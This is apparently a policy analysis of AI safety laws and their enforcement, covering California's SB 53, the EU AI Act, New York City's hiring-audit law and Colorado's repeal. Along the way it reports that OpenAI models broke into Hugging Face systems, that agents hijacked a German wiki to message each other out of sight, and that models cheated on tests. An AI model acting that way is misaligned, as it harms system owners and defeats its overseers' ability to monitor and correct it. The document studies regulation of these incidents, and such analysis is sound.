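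Snow didn't answer yes or no, but said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". Bauer-Kahan replied that there were several thresholds, for computing power, money, casualties and damage, but Snow didn't specify which he meant. He had already acknowledged that the recent incidents had come to light through voluntary disclosure rather than a legal duty. His conclusion is defensible, but the deception clause makes it less certain than his answer suggested.

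Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. This isn't evidence that companies were breaking the law. If no reportable event has occurred, a company that obeys the reporting duty and one that ignores it both file nothing, so nobody can tell them apart by counting reports. She also said the law left "gaping holes" because an attack could do serious damage without reaching $1 billion. That threshold is in the catastrophe clause, while the loss-of-control clause requires only one injury. Neither clause covers an attack that injures nobody and does a few million dollars of damage.

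The agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is sensible as a general rule, since a law on catastrophic risk has little reason to apply when a criminal steals an AI company employee's password. But at Hugging Face the intruders were the AI company's own models, a danger the legislature had included in its definition of catastrophic risk. The agency's statement gives no reason why this incident should fall below the reporting threshold.

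Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute only partly supports this. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer each year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. The Attorney General cannot widen that definition by regulation either, because the office lost the power to issue regulations before the bill passed, as Wiener told an earlier hearing transcribed by CalMatters.

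The yearly incident summary from the Office of Emergency Services is unlikely to expose the problem. It doesn't have to include events outside the definition, so readers could conclude that little is happening even when the definition is keeping the numbers low. Legislators would have to learn of the problem some other way, as they did this time.

### Would the vetoed bill have applied?

Wiener told KQED after the break-in that he still considered SB 53 strong. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident because it had several ways for an incident to become reportable. SB 1047's wording mostly supports that view.

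The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived in AGORA, defined an AI safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of four means. Two fit the break-in closely: a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither required deception, and the definition had no exception for evaluations. Under the bill, a developer had to report once it had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

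SB 1047's opening condition required an incident to *increase* the risk of critical harm, which meant something on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in was too small to increase that risk. It could also have argued that the incident exposed a danger without adding to it, because the models could already hack before they escaped. SB 53 is better worded on this point, since its test is whether the model's behaviour *demonstrates* increased risk.

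A court might well have rejected such a fine distinction, especially since the bill listed autonomous behaviour and failed controls as ways the risk could increase. Wiener's claim is therefore probably right, but the bill's wording doesn't guarantee it.

### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. National Law Review reports that the act requires yearly outside audits and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, which makes it stricter than SB 53 in those respects. But Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way, so the same doubts would have arisen even if the Illinois law, which takes effect in 2027, had been in force.

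The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets out steps developers can take to comply with the EU AI Act. Kodama and Chen write that signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Their summary does not mention any need to show deception, injury or a risk of catastrophe.

| Rule | Must the model have deceived its developer if nobody was hurt? | Words that decide the matter | Would it have caught the break-in? | Time to report |
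|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, unless damage exceeds $1 billion | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable | 15 days |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" | Probably | 72 hours |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Yes, unless damage exceeds $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Arguable | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | No | "serious cybersecurity breach" | Probably, if the model was on the EU market | 5 days |

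Whether the European rules apply depends on whether a model has reached the market, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used before then for research, development or prototyping. This could exclude OpenAI's unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol would be covered if OpenAI had already put it on the European market. The timing would also have weakened the duty, since signatories were expected to comply from August 2025 but the European Commission was not due to begin enforcement until August 2026.

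The reports differ as much as the triggers. California's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A European report must include a root cause analysis, the chain of events and corrective measures. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI could have met its duty with a few sentences, and the state would have learned less from them than from the company's voluntary disclosures.

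### Why the gap exists

A gap like California's can have three causes, one of which is deliberate narrowing. The legislature had passed SB 1047, which included wording on autonomous behaviour and failed controls, a year before it enacted a narrower definition in SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", and negotiations in September 2025 narrowed the incident definition again. This shows that legislators chose a narrow definition, but not that any of them wanted an escape like this one to go unreported.

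Another possible cause is that the drafters of SB 53 seem not to have foreseen that such an event might first happen on a small scale, with modest damage but great value as a warning. They had clearly imagined something of the sort, since the law mentions autonomous cyberattacks, models that evade control and risks from internal use. In 2024, by contrast, eight members of Congress from California had dismissed the concerns behind SB 1047 as "hypothetical".

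The remaining cause is a real trade-off, because a broad definition can bring an agency more reports than it can handle. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. If a model tried some trick in one of every hundred tests and every attempt were reportable, Anthropic's 141,000 logs would have led to 1,410 reports. Officials would have had to find the three real break-ins among them.

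A law could avoid much of this by requiring developers to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system. This rule would cover the Hugging Face case and all three Anthropic cases, provided it included less powerful models. It would exclude cheating inside a sandbox, and developers could apply it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping narrow definitions for the most burdensome disclosures and using broader ones for brief notices, with periodic or aggregated reports where speed isn't important.

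Fortune (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* report that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. The burden of reporting is therefore a weaker excuse for the present definition, although a large company may also favour stricter rules because its smaller competitors would find them harder to meet.

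## Detection, penalties and the first enforcement actions

A company covered by an AI safety law still has to decide whether to obey it. Economists often treat that decision as a calculation, an approach that draws heavily on Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

### The deterrence condition

A company that considers only money complies when the chance of punishment (*p*) times the penalty (*F*) exceeds what it would gain by breaking the rule (*C*).

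Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue has published a safety framework that commits it to further tests before it releases a new model, and the delay would cost it $100 million. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so skipping the tests would break the law. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of this developer's revenue. Even if it were certain to receive the maximum penalty for one violation, it would still gain $99 million by releasing early. Penalties would cancel the $100 million saving only if there were at least 100 violations, each with the maximum penalty, and one early release seems unlikely to involve that many. The $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for repeat violations makes no real difference.

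The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For the same developer, the maximum fine would be $600 million, six times the $100 million gain, so it should comply once it puts the chance of that fine above one in six, or about 17 per cent.

That may be harder than it sounds, because *p* combines the chance that a regulator finds a breach with the chance that it is then willing and able to punish it. If it finds two in five breaches and fines two in five of those, *p* is 16 per cent, which is just too low.

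The answer also depends heavily on *C*. A loss of $100 million is less than two days' revenue for this developer. If the delay instead let a competitor take $1 billion of its business, a $600 million fine would be too small to deter the breach even if it were certain. So the European maximum deters a company of this size from some breaches, but not from those with the most money at stake.

Daniel Nagin, an American criminologist, reviewed the research on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. This suggests that a regulator can't make up for poor detection with a bigger fine, even if the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught multiplied by the fine) stays the same. Most of the evidence concerns individuals, and a company with a legal department may weigh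 a large but unlikely fine more carefully than a burglar weighs a long sentence. Still, it is a reason to look at detection before the size of the fine.

### What the formula leaves out

Besides fining a company, the EU can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. Suppose the hypothetical developer earns $4 billion a year in the EU, a fifth of its revenue. Losing that market for three months would cost it $1 billion, which is more than the maximum fine. A withdrawal order also removes the reason for the breach, since the company released the model early in order to sell it.

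In the United States, courts can issue injunctions, which order someone to do something or stop doing it. SB 53's penalty section provides only for money, but California's attorney general can seek an injunction under the state's general law against unfair business practices. Private lawsuits also matter because damages grow with the harm done and aren't capped at $1 million. People harmed by a model can't sue under SB 53 over a missing safety report, but they can sue for negligence. A framework that the company published and then ignored would be useful evidence in such a case. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks incidents involving AI agents, already lists a lawsuit connected to the Hugging Face break-in.

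Concern for reputation encourages companies to prevent incidents and also to hide those they fail to prevent. A company that sells to banks and hospitals has good reason to fear a public finding that it skipped its safety tests, even if the fine is trivial. But the same fear works against reporting duties, because a company that reports an incident is certain to get bad publicity, while one that keeps quiet gets it only if somebody finds out.

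The formula also assumes that the company knows it is breaking the rule. A developer that doesn't monitor its models has nothing to report, and SB 53's fifteen-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident. Unless the law also requires monitoring, a developer may save money by not doing it.

### New York City's hiring law

The best-measured case of weak detection is New York City's Local Law 144, which falls outside AI safety. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use software to score or rank candidates for a job or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the software.

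The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a low ratio can keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

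For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The study doesn't show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. Many may not use such tools. Others use them but can argue that the law doesn't apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion or can overrule a human's conclusion. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it. A notice that the researchers didn't find may also exist, since an employer can send it directly to candidates. Wright and colleagues therefore called the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who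 finds nothing can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or falls outside it.

Compliance could be low or nearly complete, depending on how many of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers. If a fifth did, about 78 should have published an audit, and the 18 who published one would make a compliance rate of 23 per cent. If only a twentieth did, about 20 should have published, and the rate would be 90 per cent.

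Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have stopped using them or decided that the law didn't cover their use. The law may have done some good if it led employers to drop biased tools, but harm if employers decided they were exempt and left the public with a flattering sample.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, could have asked employers what hiring tools they used, but it relied mainly on complaints. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the department had received two complaints about these tools in two years. When the auditors made test calls about the tools to the city's helpline, staff failed to direct three out of four calls to the department.

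Even with a working helpline, complaints would be a poor way to find breaches of this law. A candidate can complain only if she knows that software judged her. Unlike the housemaids in Norway, who knew what hours they worked, she depends on the employer to tell her, and a dishonest employer will leave out the notice.

The Comptroller also checked the quality of the department's reviews. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They were only potential cases because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, but borderline cases alone can hardly explain a difference that large.

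The fines were probably not the main weakness. They start at up to $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for later violations. Each day of use counts separately, so using an unaudited tool for a year could cost an employer more than $540,000. If an audit costs an illustrative $20,000, the expected fine exceeds the cost of the audit once the chance of punishment passes about 4 per cent. With two complaints in two years, an employer could reasonably have estimated a much lower chance.

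### Europe's first requests for information

The EU could write to every important developer from the start instead of waiting for complaints, an advantage New York City lacked. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to investigate their providers on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* explains that national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems.

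The office is small for the task. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had called for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right, because 34 people can question a handful of companies closely but could do little about thousands of employers.

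The first requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' briefings, there were two kinds of request. One covered security, outside testing of models and how providers monitor models after release. The other covered compliance with copyright law and went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

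Accounts differ on when the Commission sent the requests for information. Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the companies had already received them. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates the post to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

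A more important uncertainty is whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In some other areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely, but it must answer a request made by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same two types of request under the AI Act, but only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. A system is a finished product such as a chatbot, as distinct from the model that powers it.

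Article 91 is the relevant provision for models. The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 91*, requires that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and it contains no voluntary version. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had said requests for information would become mandatory in August 2026. A model provider that received a request under Article 91 therefore could not lawfully decline it.

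Sources also disagree about the fine for ignoring a request for information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, whereas Mondaq gives 3 per cent or €15 million. Mondaq is right, since Article 101 of the Act lists ignoring a request alongside other breaches and sets one maximum for all of them. A much lower maximum for ignoring requests would weaken deterrence, because a company that had broken the rules would do better to withhold the evidence and accept the smaller fine.

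### What the Commission learned

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to a news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). All the main companies answered. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

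These are basic questions to be asking in November about events that became public in July. Commission officials said in late July that both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies' reports did not give her office a full picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported.

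One such case involved a dormant German wiki, which OpenAI's agents took over in the spring and used to send one another messages. Reuters connected the takeover to OpenAI only in September, according to Mission Local. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that a Commission spokesman would not say when. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot tell whether that duty worked. If OpenAI filed soon after discovering the takeover, the duty worked and the monitoring was slow. If it filed after the press reports, the duty may have added little.

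Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) both report legal uncertainty about whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. This uncertainty weakens any case about the incidents themselves. It does less to excuse silence, because OpenAI and Anthropic also have advanced models on the European market, and the Commission clearly has authority over how they secure and monitor those models.

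### From a request to a fine

If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can take stronger steps:

1. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92 it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, when the information it has is insufficient or when its scientific panel warns of a serious risk.

2. **Order.** Under Article 93 it can require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding and then close the matter.

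3. **Fine.** Under Article 101 it can fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send its preliminary findings and let the provider reply.

Several rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) affect how likely the office is to catch a breach. Evaluators can be given access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, up to everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did, so that the provider can't prepare the model for the tests. When choosing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or other providers over at least the previous twelve months.

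These powers go far beyond anything New York City used. An evaluation can show what a model can do today, but it is less useful for establishing what happened in a company's systems months earlier. For that, the office depends mainly on documents and logs the company chose to keep.

If a model threatens serious damage to health or safety and the provider appears, on a first look, to have broken the law, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case. These can include keeping the model off the market. In a normal case, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the evidence.

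The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. A request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The requests of August 2026 may therefore let the Commission impose fines well into the 2030s for any earlier conduct they concern.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as "a first tool of choice", with the formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), citing Euronews, says that the office sent the requests because it found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. If so, the office used its powers as the Commission had said it would.

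Imposing penalties can also provoke political retaliation. Soares reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened heavy retaliation. Such pressure affects the second half of *p*, the chance that a regulator will punish a breach it has found. A developer that expects its government to defend it may discount the maximum fine considerably.

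### Investigations in the United States

The American cases rest on weaker laws, and one case began before the summer's break-ins. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had breached SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards in case a model in that class acted against its makers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

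OpenAI denied any breach. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed this model lacked. The dispute therefore depends on how to read a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise. SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding, but a court can enforce only what the company promised, and a breach is harder to prove when the wording is ambiguous.

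Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Mission Local reported in September that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. State officials had already concluded that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, but a developer's duty to follow its own framework has no threshold of deaths or damage. If OpenAI promised in its framework to apply controls to its most capable models during internal use and did not apply them, that could be a violation even though nobody was hurt.

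The public evidence is poorly suited to proving it. OpenAI limited the outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, to 18 days of activity between 26 June and 13 July, although it acknowledged noticing irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, as saying that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains an open question. An attorney general can demand documents on these points, so his investigation could produce information that voluntary disclosure has not, even if no penalty follows.

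The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. The FTC has no AI safety statute to enforce, but it does enforce a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which could cover false claims about safety. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of that ban, but it can impose an order, often lasting many years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

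### The absence of fines

No fine or corrective order had become public in any of these cases by early December 2026.

| Authority | Step taken | Date in 2026 | Strongest likely consequence | Public outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Requests to more than 30 companies | 24 August | Withdrawal of a model, or a fine of 3 per cent of turnover | Answers under review |
| EU AI Office | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | 6 November | The same | None |
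| California attorney general | Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | Reported in September | $1 million per violation, or an injunction under general state law | None |
| Federal Trade Commission | Investigation of several AI companies | Confirmed 30 September | A long-term order, with penalties for breaking it | None |

The EU's experience with the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, suggests that it is too soon to conclude from the last column that the rules are symbolic. The act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Its first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, more than two years after the act began to apply.

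The absence of fines in the first few months is only weak evidence that the EU's rules are symbolic, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an observer initially thinks the rules are equally likely to be serious or symbolic. Suppose also that a serious regulator has a 5 per cent chance of issuing a fine in its first four months and a 70 per cent chance within three years, while a symbolic one never issues any. After four months without a fine, the observer should lower the probability that the rules are serious from 50 per cent to about 49. After three years without one, the probability should be about 23 per cent. The absence of fines becomes informative only once a serious regulator would probably have issued one.

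Fines are also an incomplete measure of enforcement, because a company that obeys the law pays none and one that offers binding commitments may change its practices without being fined. Requests for information, by contrast, take a regulator little effort and are easy to publicise. When an EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission marked the day by sending such requests to Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reported. Edelman would have noticed that a worried public hears about these requests but never sees the companies' answers.

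The Commission's response to the answers is better evidence of real control than the number of fines. In November a group of civil society organisations, with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to follow the requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it because, according to Uuk, the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. This second request matters more for detection. New York City's agency looked at 32 companies and missed most of what the state's auditors found, so a regulator can ask questions and still have a very low *p*. If the AI Office never tests a model or checks a company's logs, developers will learn that a plausible answer is enough.

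The silence of California's attorney general is somewhat more informative. SB 53 had applied for eleven months by early December, and the Midas Project's complaint concerns a published framework and a model that OpenAI had already released. Investigating it would take far less time than reconstructing what hundreds of agents did inside OpenAI's systems. The attorney general may have privately concluded that OpenAI's reading of its framework was reasonable, which would be a legitimate result, but other developers would not learn from it how precisely they have to follow their published commitments.

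## Delay, amendment and repeal after enactment

SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it, which left its opponents little time to change it. Colorado gave companies more than twenty months to prepare for its first AI law, and the EU gave them two years to prepare for most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Lawmakers replaced Colorado's law and postponed the EU's rules before any company had to comply.

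### Why the waiting period matters

A waiting period is useful because companies need time to change their systems, regulators need time to write detailed rules, and mistakes are easier to fix before a law applies. But it also means that politicians get credit for the law at the signing, before its costs arrive. The companies that will bear those costs know the date and have time to organise against the law.

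Delaying a rule saves companies money even if its text stays the same. Suppose a rule will cost 2,000 companies $60,000 a year each. A five-month delay saves them $50 million in total, which would pay for a lot of lobbying. Most of the people the rule would have protected during those months don't know it would have protected them.

Opposition is likely to be strongest before a law starts to apply, when a company can still avoid the whole cost of complying. Once it has hired staff and finished its first assessments, repeal saves it only the running costs, and it may even want to keep the law so that its competitors face the same expense. A company that expects a repeal also has a reason to put off preparing, and if many companies are unprepared, that becomes an argument for another delay.

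### Colorado's first AI act

Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 on 8 May 2024, the last scheduled day of its session. The act addressed algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people worse because of their race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The act required developers to use reasonable care to avoid such discrimination, The Hill reported. It also required businesses using the systems to assess the systems' impact and run a programme to manage the risks.

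Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May and asked for changes the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he signed "with reservations" and told industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said his statement "sounded more like a veto".

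This gave both sides something, as the Norwegian parliament had done with its housemaid law. The sponsors could announce a new law. Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a June press release from the campaign of Manny Rutinel, one of the act's House sponsors, called it "groundbreaking legislation that will protect Colorado consumers". Opponents, with whom the governor already agreed, had almost two years to persuade everyone else, and they began within a week. AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a joint letter to Polis circulated by a lenders' trade association, said that its signatories represented thousands of Colorado companies and shared his concern about the act's effect on industry.

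By mid-June the governor, the attorney general and the act's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had publicly promised to revise it. They planned to move away from advance disclosure and have the attorney general investigate discrimination after the fact. The law that finally passed did nearly the opposite, keeping the disclosures and dropping the duty to prevent discrimination.

Legislators took two years to agree on a revision. In a special session in August 2025, a proposal failed that would have made developers jointly liable with the businesses using their tools. The legislature instead delayed the start date from February to June 2026. Polis convened a working group that autumn.

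National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) recounts that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act on 9 April 2026. xAI argued that designing an AI model is protected speech and that Colorado was forcing it to rebuild its product around the state's views on fairness. On 24 April the US Department of Justice asked to join the case, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law. Three days later the court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 act before it had applied to anyone.

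Commentators disagree about what caused the repeal. Mondaq suggests that the main catalyst was a December 2025 presidential order against state AI laws, while National Law Review partly credits the lawsuit. The order and the lawsuit probably made legislators more eager to finish. But the governor had wanted changes since the day he signed the first act, and the working group started months before xAI sued. The legislature adopted the group's proposal largely intact. Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, described the first as "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

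### What Colorado removed and what it kept

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces most duties to prevent discrimination with duties to inform the people affected.

| Outcome | Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Dropped | Risk-management programme | Required | None |
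| Dropped | Impact assessment | Required | None |
| Dropped | Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Required | None |
| Kept | Notice before the decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Kept | Explanation after an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Kept | Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Required, but not for scores or predictions |
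| Changed | Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Changed | Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the breach |
| Changed | Small businesses | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |
| Added | Contracts that shift liability for one's own discrimination | Not addressed | Void |

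Colorado's new act applies to tools whose output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes this as a higher threshold than the 2024 act's. It is still much lower than the threshold in New York City's hiring law. The Colorado act would probably cover an employer that uses a score as one factor among five, but New York City's law might not.

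The act also has large exemptions. Most of it doesn't apply to hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. Insurers that follow a separate Colorado statute count as complying.

### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify digital law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems would have begun.

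The omnibus delayed those duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and lending. It delayed them by twelve months, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The original Act largely exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If the cutoff for that exemption moves with the new dates, some systems sold during the delay may never have to comply.

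In the recitals to the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council explain that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise and assess them. They also promise that the changes will not reduce the level of protection. The Council's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, adds an economic reason, describing the omnibus as a step towards a more competitive Europe.

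Late standards are a good reason for a delay, but the omnibus also changed the substance of some rules. The Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding, which is an easier duty to meet. The independent online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. This is too generous, because the original duty had applied since February 2025.

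The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A system now qualifies if its intended purpose, as determined by the company that provides it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant only for convenience or better performance is excluded. This could spare many harmless features needless paperwork, but it also lets providers determine much of what the law requires of a product by how they describe it.

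Another part of the package made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers purpose-built "nudifier" apps, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. A person or business using a system breaks the ban only if they set out to make such material. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, called the ban on nudifiers "a key part of the Parliament’s mandate" in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

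### The federal effort to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress could therefore remove the duties in California's law without the state's consent.

Congress has refused several times to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass a moratorium, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They considered adding it to the yearly defence bill but left it out after opposition from both parties.

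On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so this one relied on lawsuits and money. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband grants to any state whose AI rules were "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law could already pre-empt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such power.

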